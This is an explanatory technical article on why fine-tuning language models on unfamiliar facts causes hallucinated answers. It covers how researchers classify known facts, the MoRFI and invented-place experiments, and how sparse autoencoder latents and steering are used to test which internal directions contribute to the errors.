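# Using sparse autoencoder features to find directions that cause hallucinated answers in fine-tuned language models

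## Hallucination, fine-tuning and sparse autoencoders

A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent answer that is factually wrong. Models pick up most of their facts during pre-training, the long first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then train them further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on facts it could not state before can make it hallucinate answers to questions it previously answered correctly.

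*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., 2026) shows that fine-tuning a model on invented places can make it wrong about real ones. The invented names were spliced together from the names of real places. "Bergadena", for example, combined Bergamo and Pasadena, and the training data put it in Greece. Before fine-tuning, the model placed Milan in Italy. Afterwards it scored "Greece" above "Italy" for Milan, although no training example claimed anything false about the city. With 10,000 invented names, accuracy on known facts kept out of the training data fell 10.3 percentage points from its peak, and with a million names it fell 39. With random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee instead of names, it fell 2.1 points at 10,000 and never more than about 4.

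Experiments like this one use closed-book question answering, in which the model gets a question and no document, so it must answer from its weights. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed the setup that later work follows. They varied the share of training examples containing unknown facts, which the model had failed to state under repeated prompting before fine-tuning, and found that models learn these examples much more slowly than the rest. Definitions of hallucination differ a little between papers. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, while Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, count every answer that does not match the reference answer. The *MoRFI* count includes questions the model could never answer, so measuring the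 damage from fine-tuning requires a comparison with another model.

Fine-tuning can change every one of a model's billions of weights, and an accuracy score doesn't show which changes matter for the Milan example. A narrower question is whether some direction in the model's internal state can be shown to contribute to the wrong answer. A direction here is a fixed vector that is present to a greater or lesser degree while the model processes the question. Finding one would help show what fine-tuning did to the fact. If the model still stores the fact but fails to retrieve it, correcting the internal state might bring it back. Dimakopoulos and colleagues report cases that look like this. One of their models, fine-tuned only on unknown facts, gets a country question wrong (the right answer is Canada) but gets it right when they shift its internal state along a single direction. One restored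 answer proves little, since a direction that simply made "Canada" more likely would repair every question with that answer and damage the others.

### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models in *MoRFI*, that vector has 4,096 entries. It is the residual stream: every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. With $h^{\ell}$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, the update is

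$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})), \qquad h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell})).$$

Attention brings in information from other token positions, the MLP (a small feed-forward network) processes each position separately, and LayerNorm rescales the input to both. Layers add to the vector rather than replacing it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. If experimenters add a vector of their own halfway through the model, every later layer receives the altered sum.

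Fine-tuning on unknown facts changes the residual stream. For known entities outside the training data, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last token of the entity's name, at layer 14, and measured its drift from its position before fine-tuning (one minus the cosine similarity). The drift reached about 5% within the first pass through the data, whether the training data used invented names or random identifiers, and they attribute this part to the model learning the question format. It then stopped rising with random identifiers but went on to about 11% with invented names. The larger drift in the condition where the model forgets more is suggestive, but this measure gives only the size of the movement, not which directions make it up.

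The individual entries of the vector, which interpretability researchers often call neurons, are poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains how a network can represent more features (properties such as "is a city") than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If one of these directions lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron reads 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three. When a single feature is active, projecting onto each direction gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the others, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative readings. When two are active, each reads only 0.5. This interference is tolerable only if features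 are sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that most potential collisions never happen when few features are active on any given input. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), there are far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, neurons that match a single feature seem to be rare in large language models.

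Overlap also gives one account of the Milan error. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as a memory that pairs a vector for each subject, its key $k$, with an output direction $u$ for the answer. One small training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" then changes the score of Greece for Milan by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_{\text{Greece}},\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle,$$

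where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The left factor is how hard the step pushes towards Greece. The right factor is the overlap between the two keys, and it decides how much of the push reaches Milan. Before any fine-tuning, the invented names had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to real cities, against 0.45 for the random identifiers, and two kinds of half-scrambled name fell between them both in overlap and in the forgetting they caused. The account is deliberately rough. It predicts which names do more damage, and it does not predict how much.

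### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, the task is to recover the directions from the vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that attempts this. It takes an activation vector $h$ and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = a(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder multiplies $h$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity $a$, typically one that sets negative values to zero. The result $z$ is a long list of numbers, one for each latent. Each number is that latent's activation, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, Dimakopoulos and colleagues used a ready-made SAE with 32,768 latents, eight for every entry of the residual stream.

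Training adjusts both matrices and both biases over a large sample of activation vectors. In its common form the objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises activation, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Some designs drop the sum and fix the number of latents that may be active.

Without the sparsity term, an SAE can reconstruct $h$ perfectly and still reveal nothing new. For example, it could use two latents per neuron, one for the neuron's positive values and one for its negative values. About as many latents would then be active as $h$ has entries. A sparse solution uses far fewer. One SAE for the small model Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 are active on a token. If the model's own features are sparse, a dictionary that reconstructs each vector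 from a few directions has a fair chance of containing those features. For this reason, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) bases its causal analysis of language models on such latents. Earlier analyses used neurons and attention heads, which were hard to interpret.

A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let $h = (3, 1)$ and let the decoder bias be zero. Latent 1 has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and activation 2, and latent 2 has direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 1.5. Then

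$$\hat{h} = 2\,(0.6, 0.8) + 1.5\,(1, 0) = (1.2, 1.6) + (1.5, 0) = (2.7, 1.6),$$

and the reconstruction error is $h - \hat{h} = (0.3, -0.6)$. The squared error is 0.45 and the activations sum to 3.5, so the loss is $0.45 + 3.5\lambda$.

Activations of 1.25 and 2.25 would have rebuilt $h$ exactly, and they also sum to 3.5. The encoder didn't produce them because it computes all its activations in a single step and can't search for the best combination. With these activations, latent 1's share of the vector would have been $(0.75, 1)$ instead of $(1.2, 1.6)$, so how much of the model's state a latent accounts for depends partly on the SAE. The model also computes with the part of $h$ that the reconstruction misses. An experimenter who removes latent 1 from the reconstruction and compares the outcome with the original $h$ has therefore removed both the latent and this error. For this reason,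 Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the full reconstruction as their baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*.

### Latents and features

A latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, while a feature is a property that the language model itself represents. Many papers use the words interchangeably, but a latent may not match any feature, because the SAE is trained only for reconstruction and sparsity.

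Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that a latent can stay inactive on some tokens that have the property it appears to detect. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that appeared to detect tokens beginning with S and did so fairly well, but it stayed inactive on "short", which the model can spell. Another latent, specific to "short", was active there, and its direction contained a "starts with S" component. Ablating this second latent (setting its activation to zero) sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but the effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The sparsity penalty accounts for this. Because "short" always starts with S, including the letter information in the word's latent lets the SAE use one active latent instead of two without worsening reconstruction.

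They reproduced the effect with four artificial features whose true directions they knew. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the more general latent stopped activating in exactly those cases. They report such absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. Similarly, in the Milan case, a latent that seems to stand for "European city" could easily be inactive on Milan because a more specific latent carries the same information. Another limit is that a feature need not be a single direction, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work on features with more complicated geometry.

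Given these problems, a latent's label is weak evidence of what the latent does, since it is usually a guess from the texts on which the latent is most active. Latents can still be useful for finding the causes of hallucination, and a direction can affect an answer even if it has no good label.

### Association and cause

A latent that is more active when the fine-tuned model answers wrongly is only a candidate cause of the errors. It may contribute to them, or it may respond to obscure place names, which the model gets wrong for unrelated reasons. Fine-tuning could also have raised the latent's activation and the error rate through separate mechanisms. The recorded activations could look identical in all three cases, and collecting more of them would not distinguish them.

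An intervention can show whether the latent helps cause the error or only accompanies it, because it changes the latent's contribution to the residual stream while leaving the weights, question and prompt unchanged. If the latent helps cause the error, removing its contribution or pushing the residual stream vector the opposite way along the latent's direction (steering) should restore some correct answers. If it only accompanies the error, accuracy should not improve. Hoang and colleagues argue that, in interpretability generally, evidence from activations does not establish a causal contribution, and a causal claim requires intervening and measuring the change.

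Candidate latents often fail this test. Dimakopoulos and colleagues ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between a model fine-tuned only on known facts and one fine-tuned only on unknown facts. They then steered the unknown-only model with high-ranking latents, in both directions and at one fixed strength. Accuracy rose in 11% of the trials for Llama 3.1 8B, 24% for Gemma 2 9B and 33% for Mistral 7B. In most groups, steering lowered accuracy on average. The sample is biased towards failure because it contains only latents that their selection method had rejected, and some might have worked at another strength. Even so, the activations of these latents differed greatly between the two models, so someone comparing activations alone would have proposed them as causes.

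The problem extends beyond facts to reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that SAEs can favour simple correlates of reasoning, and in its small steering study, benchmark results changed very little.

Steering along an arbitrary direction also disturbs the model, so experimenters compare a successful intervention with the same intervention on other latents, which serve as controls. Even if steering along a direction restores an answer, something else may have caused the model to lose it. Dimakopoulos and colleagues caution that their steering results show that their directions influence the recovery of facts, but do not establish those directions as the mechanism of forgetting.

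Experimenters first produce the hallucinations through controlled fine-tuning, so that they know which facts the model could state beforehand. They then choose an SAE that still describes the fine-tuned model's activations, use it to select candidate latents, and intervene on each candidate and on controls. They can judge whether a direction contributes to the wrong answers only after these interventions.

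## Producing hallucinations under controlled fine-tuning

A wrong answer from an ordinary chatbot could come from a gap in the pre-training data, a badly worded prompt or any of several later stages of training, and researchers can rarely tell which from the answer alone. Those who want to find a cause inside the model therefore produce the errors deliberately. They take a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and work out which facts it can already state. They then fine-tune copies of it on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and ask every copy the same test questions. If the copies trained on more unknown facts make more mistakes, the training data is the likely reason, because nearly everything else was the same.

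### Deciding which facts a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues sort facts with a procedure called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). Their facts come from EntityQuestions, a public dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata knowledge base into short questions with one reference answer each. A base model has had no training in answering questions, so each prompt opens with four solved questions of the same kind. The choice of solved questions can change the answer, and for this reason they use ten prompts per fact, each with a different random set. Every prompt yields one greedy answer, for which the model always outputs its most probable next token, and sixteen sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which occasionally lets less probable tokens through. For a question $q$, a reference answer $a$ and a model $M$, the two scores are

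$$P_{\text{Correct}}(q,a;M,T{=}0) = \frac{\text{correct greedy answers}}{10}, \qquad P_{\text{Correct}}(q,a;M,T{>}0) = \frac{\text{correct sampled answers}}{160}.$$

The scores put each fact in one of four classes. The examples are real ones for PaLM 2-S, the Google model in their study.

| Class | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example (reference answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
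| MaybeKnown | some correct | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

For the question about Toledo District in Belize, the greedy answer was the correct one, Punta Gorda, under some prompts and Belmopan, the national capital, under others. If six of the ten prompts produced Punta Gorda, the greedy score would be 0.6 and the fact would be MaybeKnown. If all ten produced Belmopan, the class would depend on the 160 sampled answers. A single "Punta Gorda" among them would give a score of about 0.006 and make the fact WeaklyKnown. If there were none, the fact would be Unknown. Every class except Unknown counts as known.

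The cut-off at zero can put facts in the wrong class. If a model gives the right answer in 1% of its samples and the samples are independent, it misses all 160 times with probability $0.99^{160} \approx 0.20$, so about one in five such facts is labelled Unknown. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. A model that guesses among countries and is right 2% of the time will be right at least once in 160 tries with probability $1 - 0.98^{160} \approx 0.96$, and the fact is then labelled WeaklyKnown. Lucky guesses may partly explain why, in Dimakopoulos and colleagues' data for Gemma 2 9B, only 506 of 7,890 questions about a place's country are Unknown, compared with 3,751 of 6,721 about where a person was educated.

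Still, the labels predict later behaviour well. After fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whichever class of facts it had trained on. With training stopped early, it answered at least 95% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly. The Unknown label was less reliable when fewer than ten prompts were used. Labelling requires 170 answers per fact, and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

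Kaplan and colleagues ask the model each question 20 times, with three solved examples in the prompt. They keep only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and discard those in between. This gives them a cleaner signal but leaves out the facts that fine-tuning damages most.

### Slow learning and rising errors

Gekhman and colleagues fixed the size of the training set and varied the percentage of unknown facts in it. They trained the model for up to 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it reproduced every training answer. No test fact appeared in the training set, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in pre-training.

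In the mixture with half known and half unknown facts, accuracy on a separate development set peaked early. At the peak, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as the model learned the rest. Across the mixtures, the best stopping point came after 5 to 10 epochs.

Models trained on a higher share of unknown facts were less accurate at every training length, but because the dataset size was fixed, each added unknown fact also replaced a known one. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the unknown facts from each mixture and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference. At 50 epochs, the models trained without the unknown facts were clearly more accurate, and the gap grew with the number of facts removed. So the unknown examples did little harm before the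 model learned them.

They also fitted a linear regression to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken after every epoch from all the mixtures. With $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ for the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model answers correctly, and $|D|$ for the size of the dataset, the fit was

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|},$$

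in percentage points, with an $R^2$ of 0.86. For a fully learned dataset of known facts the equation gives 44.2%, and for a fully learned dataset of unknown facts it gives 28.6%. Only 8.3 of the 15.6 points between them are harm from the unknown facts. The other 7.3 are the benefit that known examples would have brought. Anyone who compares a known-only model with an unknown-only model is measuring both, and the second part has little to do with forgetting.

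Real forgetting also occurs, and it is clearest in the unknown-only model because its training set never changes. The model correctly answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions when training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 epochs. It had evidently learned to answer in the required form from unknown facts alone, and it lost the known facts later.

A further experiment replaced the reference answer of every unknown fact in the half-and-half mixture with "I don't know". With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at 50 epochs. With the replacement, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at early stopping and 55.6% at 50 epochs, but its accuracy on those it answered was 61.8% both times. Much of the higher accuracy comes from the model skipping hard questions. The stable accuracy is more informative, since it suggests that seeing the questions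 doesn't lower accuracy unless the model also learns the new answers.

All of this comes from a single model. Gekhman and colleagues say so themselves and give the computing cost as the reason.

### The MoRFI training runs

Dimakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models with public weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3. Their version of EntityQuestions has 81,700 training questions, 10,461 development questions and 10,481 test questions, covering twelve relations such as a place's country, a person's birthplace or a musician's record label. They ran SliCK separately for each model because the models answer different questions correctly. Of the training questions, 33% were Unknown for Llama, 38% for Gemma and 39% for Mistral.

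From these they built seven mixtures per model, with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% unknown facts. All seven are the same size, so a model trained on more unknown facts does not also train for more steps. The relations need balancing too, because a random draw of unknown facts would contain many questions about schools and spouses and few about countries, and a change inside the model could then reflect the topic of the questions. They list the size of the smallest SliCK class for each relation, and for Llama these sizes add up to 6,402 questions. A mixture built from those counts could keep the relations in the same proportions at every percentage.

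Each model was fine-tuned on each of the seven mixtures in separate runs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs. Another run for each mixture stopped when accuracy on the development set was best, always before the tenth epoch, bringing the total to 42 checkpoints per model. Every run updated all the weights at a constant learning rate, chosen for each model so that all the mixtures converged within 50 epochs. Llama's rate was more than four times Gemma's, so differences between the models could partly reflect the training settings.

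In all three models accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and it fell further with longer training. The known-only and unknown-only models, the two ends of the range, scored as follows on the development questions:

| Model | Known-only | Unknown-only | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 15.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31.9% | 15.7% | 16.2 |

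The gaps are close to the 15.6 points that the regression for PaLM 2-S predicts. If the same proportions hold here, which can't be determined from these figures, nearly half of each gap would come from the missing benefit of known examples.

The two extreme mixtures would have been enough to show the effect, but the five in between were included for a later search for latents whose activation rises or falls steadily with the percentage of unknown facts.

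### What the error count hides

Dimakopoulos and colleagues count every mismatch as a hallucination. They argue that a wrong answer is a fluent false statement, because the models had no training in declining to answer and the questions call for short factual answers. By this measure, the unknown-only Llama model hallucinates on 82.2% of the development questions. The known-only model, which should have hallucinated least, does so on 66.7%. The 15.5-point difference is about a fifth of the unknown-only model's errors. It is also a net figure, so it doesn't show how many questions the unknown-only model gets right and the known-only model gets wrong.

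Most of the errors are on questions that the known-only model also fails. Some of them aren't false statements. For example, one of the paper's sample questions is where Warialda Rail is located, and the expected answer is New South Wales. A model that answered "Australia" would be right, but its answer would still be counted as a hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues found that exact matching agreed closely with a more lenient measure based on shared words, but that measure would also reject "Australia" because it shares no word with "New South Wales".

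Kaplan and colleagues use a stricter count that covers only HighlyKnown facts. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training data reached 93% in the first epochs, then fell by about 15 points. Without the unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%. Every error on this test set involves a fact that the model could state reliably before this training, so the drop is much closer to pure forgetting than the similar 15.5-point drop for Llama in the *MoRFI* runs.

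Fine-tuning also teaches a format, as the rise to 93% illustrates. SliCK tests the base model with solved examples in the prompt, whereas the fine-tuned *MoRFI* models are given only a question after the line "Answer the following question." Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would therefore mix the effect of lost facts with the effect of the new prompt format. The change of format also alters the model internally, as the early drift of about 5% in the study by Kaplan and colleagues showed. The known-only model is a better baseline because it has learned the same format from the same number of examples.

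A model fine-tuned only on known facts is an imperfect control because it can lose facts too. When Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen on HighlyKnown facts only, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts dropped from roughly 15–17% to 4–5%, while the model trained on a mixture that included unknown facts stayed near 14%. Similarly, PaLM 2-S answered 8.5% of the WeaklyKnown questions correctly after 50 epochs on HighlyKnown facts, compared with 12.2% after 50 epochs on unknown ones. Training on easy facts apparently makes some half-remembered facts harder to retrieve. The known-only mixture in *MoRFI* draws on a broader range of known facts, which may reduce this problem.

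Overfitting is the other confound. Fifty epochs is a long time to train on a few thousand questions, and Gekhman and colleagues describe the damage as a form of overfitting. When they removed the unknown facts, their models lost very little accuracy between early stopping and 50 epochs, so long training alone was not enough to cause the damage. But activations can shift over 50 epochs in ways that don't affect accuracy, so Dimakopoulos and colleagues give more weight to latents that follow the percentage of unknown facts than to latents that follow the number of epochs.

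### Cloned answers, limited capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why a model that learns that Benedict is in Hubbard County loses facts about other places. The behavioural explanation is that every training example rewards giving an answer, even when the model has no knowledge to draw on, so the model learns to answer without support. If this is right, any unknown facts should do similar damage. The capacity explanation is that storage is limited, so new facts displace old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and be spread widely. The interference explanation is that a new fact disturbs old facts with similar internal representations, so the damage should be concentrated among similar entities.

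The behavioural explanation already had good evidence before their study. Gekhman and colleagues tested their models on seven relations that were absent from the training data and found the same pattern. In the regression for these relations, the coefficient for learned unknown facts was −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the trained relations. Training on questions about where things are located thus made the model worse at questions about who founded them, and they took this as a sign that it was learning to give ungrounded answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports a compatible result. According to Gekhman and colleagues, it found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers that came with unfamiliar examples in training. This explains how a model responds where it has no knowledge, but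 it explains less well why the model would go wrong on Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues also cite *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (Zucchet et al., 2025) for the observation that training gradually shifts models towards answers their earlier knowledge does not support.

Kaplan and colleagues used their invented places to tell the explanations apart. Gekhman and colleagues had decided against made-up facts because they worried that a model might treat them differently from real ones. But invented places allow a comparison that real facts don't, between name-like entities and random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a difference in how well it learned them can't explain the gap in forgetting, which at a million facts was 39 points with name-like entities and about 4 with random identifiers.

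The researchers made the half-scrambled names by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The second column below shows the names' average cosine similarity to real cities in the base model. The third shows the average probability of "city" assigned by a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise cities from the model's internal vectors.

| Entity names | Similarity to real cities | Probe: "is a city" | Points lost at 10,000 facts |
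|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss increases with each increase in similarity. The type of answer hardly mattered. With a million facts, the loss was 38 to 41 points for name-like entities and about 4 points for identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

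This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least up to a million facts, because storing a million identifiers also takes up capacity and did almost no harm. I would be slower to dismiss the behavioural explanation, because a habit can be specific to a kind of question. A model could learn to answer confidently about strings like Loc_fcfb46ee without changing how it answers about cities, but a habit learned on city-like names could easily spread to real cities. The experiment therefore rules out a habit that spreads equally to all questions, but not one that spreads more to similar questions. The damage to untrained relations also still needs an explanation.

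### The associative-memory formula

The interference explanation has a mathematical form, and the single training step on Bergadena was its simplest case. Kaplan and colleagues write the model's store of facts as a matrix $W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}$, which adds up one term for each stored subject $x$, with $k_x$ for its key and $u_{f(x)}$ for the output direction of its answer. Each new fact adds another term. If the keys were all at right angles, the terms would never mix. They aren't, so every new fact nudges the scores of the old ones, and over $M$ new facts the nudges accumulate. For an old fact $h$, the probability of forgetting is roughly

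$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2,$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $m_h$ is the lead of the right answer over its closest competitor before fine-tuning, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Forgetting should rise with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and facts with a small lead should go first. The last prediction fits what happened to MaybeKnown facts in Qwen 2.5 1.5B: accuracy on them fell by about 21 points, against 13 for HighlyKnown ones.

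The formula does worse when both the number of facts and the type of name change. With a million random identifiers at an average similarity of 0.45, $S_h$ averages at least $10^6 \times 0.45^2 \approx 200{,}000$. With 10,000 name-like entities, it can't exceed 10,000, because no squared cosine is larger than 1. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all inputs and harmless, and the identifiers' harmful overlap is far below 0.45. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts orderings, which it does when the number of facts is fixed.

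The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, although the same study measured them moving. It further assumes that no two new facts share an answer, but the experiment used up to a million places spread across the world's countries, so places often shared an answer.

### Learning new facts without the damage

Self-distillation is the remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose for cases where the model has to learn the new facts. They first train for one epoch on known facts, so that the model learns the format, and freeze a copy as the "teacher". Training then continues on the full mixture with the loss

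$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}},$$

in which the second term penalises the model for moving its probabilities over next tokens away from the teacher's. The model can still learn that Benedict is in Hubbard County, but it pays for every other change in its predictions along the way.

With self-distillation, accuracy on known facts outside the training data ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned nearly as many of the unknown facts (93.4% versus 94.6%). Methods that restrain the weights directly did much worse. The best of them, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, finished at 83.4% on the known facts, compared with 90.8% for self-distillation and 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation also helped on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, where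 accuracy fell 1.7 points instead of 7.4, though that test used only 229 questions.

In a follow-up experiment, applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10, the same as with no penalty. So the damage comes from competition among plausible answers, as the interference explanation predicts. But a penalty on changed predictions would also restrain a bad answering habit, so its success doesn't show which of the two is the cause.

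Freezing parts of the network is a cruder remedy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the known ones. Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole network. Across the parts they tried, accuracy on known facts fell roughly in line with the number of new facts learned. Their appendices are inconsistent about training the whole attention block, which the discussion of larger models calls insufficient to prevent forgetting.

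A self-distilled model would be a useful addition to the *MoRFI* design. It has learned the unknown facts and kept most of the known ones, so a latent that changes as much in it as in an ordinary model fine-tuned only on unknown facts is unlikely to cause the errors.

### Lost or unreachable facts

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't retrieve. Dimakopoulos and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that most factual errors in language models are retrieval failures, though this may not hold for errors caused by fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that interference may impair retrieval of a fact without erasing it.

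The paper's formula suggests that fine-tuning makes facts unreachable rather than erasing them. Fine-tuning adds terms to $W$ and removes none, so the term that pairs Milan with Italy remains even after Greece has replaced Italy as the model's answer. The formula is an idealisation, and real weights have no separate slot for Milan. The drop in WeaklyKnown facts after training on HighlyKnown ones also suggests that facts become unreachable, because that training introduced no new facts that could have overwritten them.

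Researchers could partly test whether a fact survived fine-tuning by running SliCK again on the fine-tuned model. If the fact had moved from HighlyKnown to WeaklyKnown, sampling could still recover it. If it had moved to Unknown, it might be lost, or recovering it might take a stronger method, such as intervening on the model's activations. With either method, a correct answer is evidence that the fact survived, unless it was a lucky guess, but a failure is only weak evidence that the fact was lost.

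The explanations also differ on whether a single direction could restore many facts. In the interference formula, the push on each old fact is close to random, so each fact would need its own correction. Milan might drift towards Greece, for example, and Lyon towards Peru. A habit of answering without support, or a general fault in how the model looks up places, would affect many questions, and one direction could plausibly represent it. Dimakopoulos and colleagues report single directions that restore answers across several relations, which fits a shared fault better than interference alone.

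## Choosing a sparse autoencoder for a fine-tuned model

In this kind of study, the directions an experimenter tries come from an SAE's dictionary, so the choice of SAE partly determines whether they find one direction that restores many facts. The base model's SAE learned its dictionary from that model's activations, which fine-tuning changes. An experimenter can still use that SAE, train another on the fine-tuned model, or train a crosscoder, which learns a joint dictionary for both models.

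Using a ready-made SAE requires the least compute, since training one from scratch can take hundreds of millions of tokens. Several research groups publish suites of SAEs covering the layers of a model or model family. Dimakopoulos and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 9B, from the Gemma Scope suite, and for Llama 3.1 8B, from Llama Scope. For Mistral 7B they used one with 65,536 latents from Engels and colleagues (2025). Google's newer suite, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the 1B model it offers SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents.

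### What a base-model dictionary can miss

A base-model SAE gives every checkpoint the same dictionary. Latent 10007 stands for the same direction in all 42 fine-tuned Llama checkpoints, so researchers can follow its activation as the share of unknown facts rises. But the dictionary may have no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created.

For example, suppose that fine-tuning adds the direction $n = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and that the SAE has latents only for the first two axes. When the model adds one unit of $n$, latent 1 rises by 0.6. The rest, $(0, 0, 0.8)$, goes into the reconstruction error and accounts for 64% of the squared length of the change. Latent 1 would rise along with the hallucinations, but steering against it would undo only the 0.6 component. A real dictionary has many more latents than dimensions, so some combination of them could probably express $n$. But the encoder wasn't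 trained to detect that combination, so a new direction would probably appear as small changes in many latents plus a larger error.

This matters more if fine-tuning often creates new directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) review earlier studies in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and find that fine-tuning seems mostly to adjust what a model already has, but they consider the evidence inconclusive. Dimakopoulos and colleagues cite *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward and colleagues, 2025) as showing that fine-tuning repurposes existing latents. If the same holds for fine-tuning on unknown facts, a base-model dictionary should contain most of the directions a hallucination study needs.

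### Evidence on transfer

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs transfer between base models and their chat versions, using three pairs of models. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, then swapped the SAEs within each pair. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, the base SAE did nearly as well as the chat model's own SAE, although it used more latents per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The SAEs did not transfer on the first-generation Gemma 2B, which the researchers attribute to an unusually large difference between the weights of the two versions.

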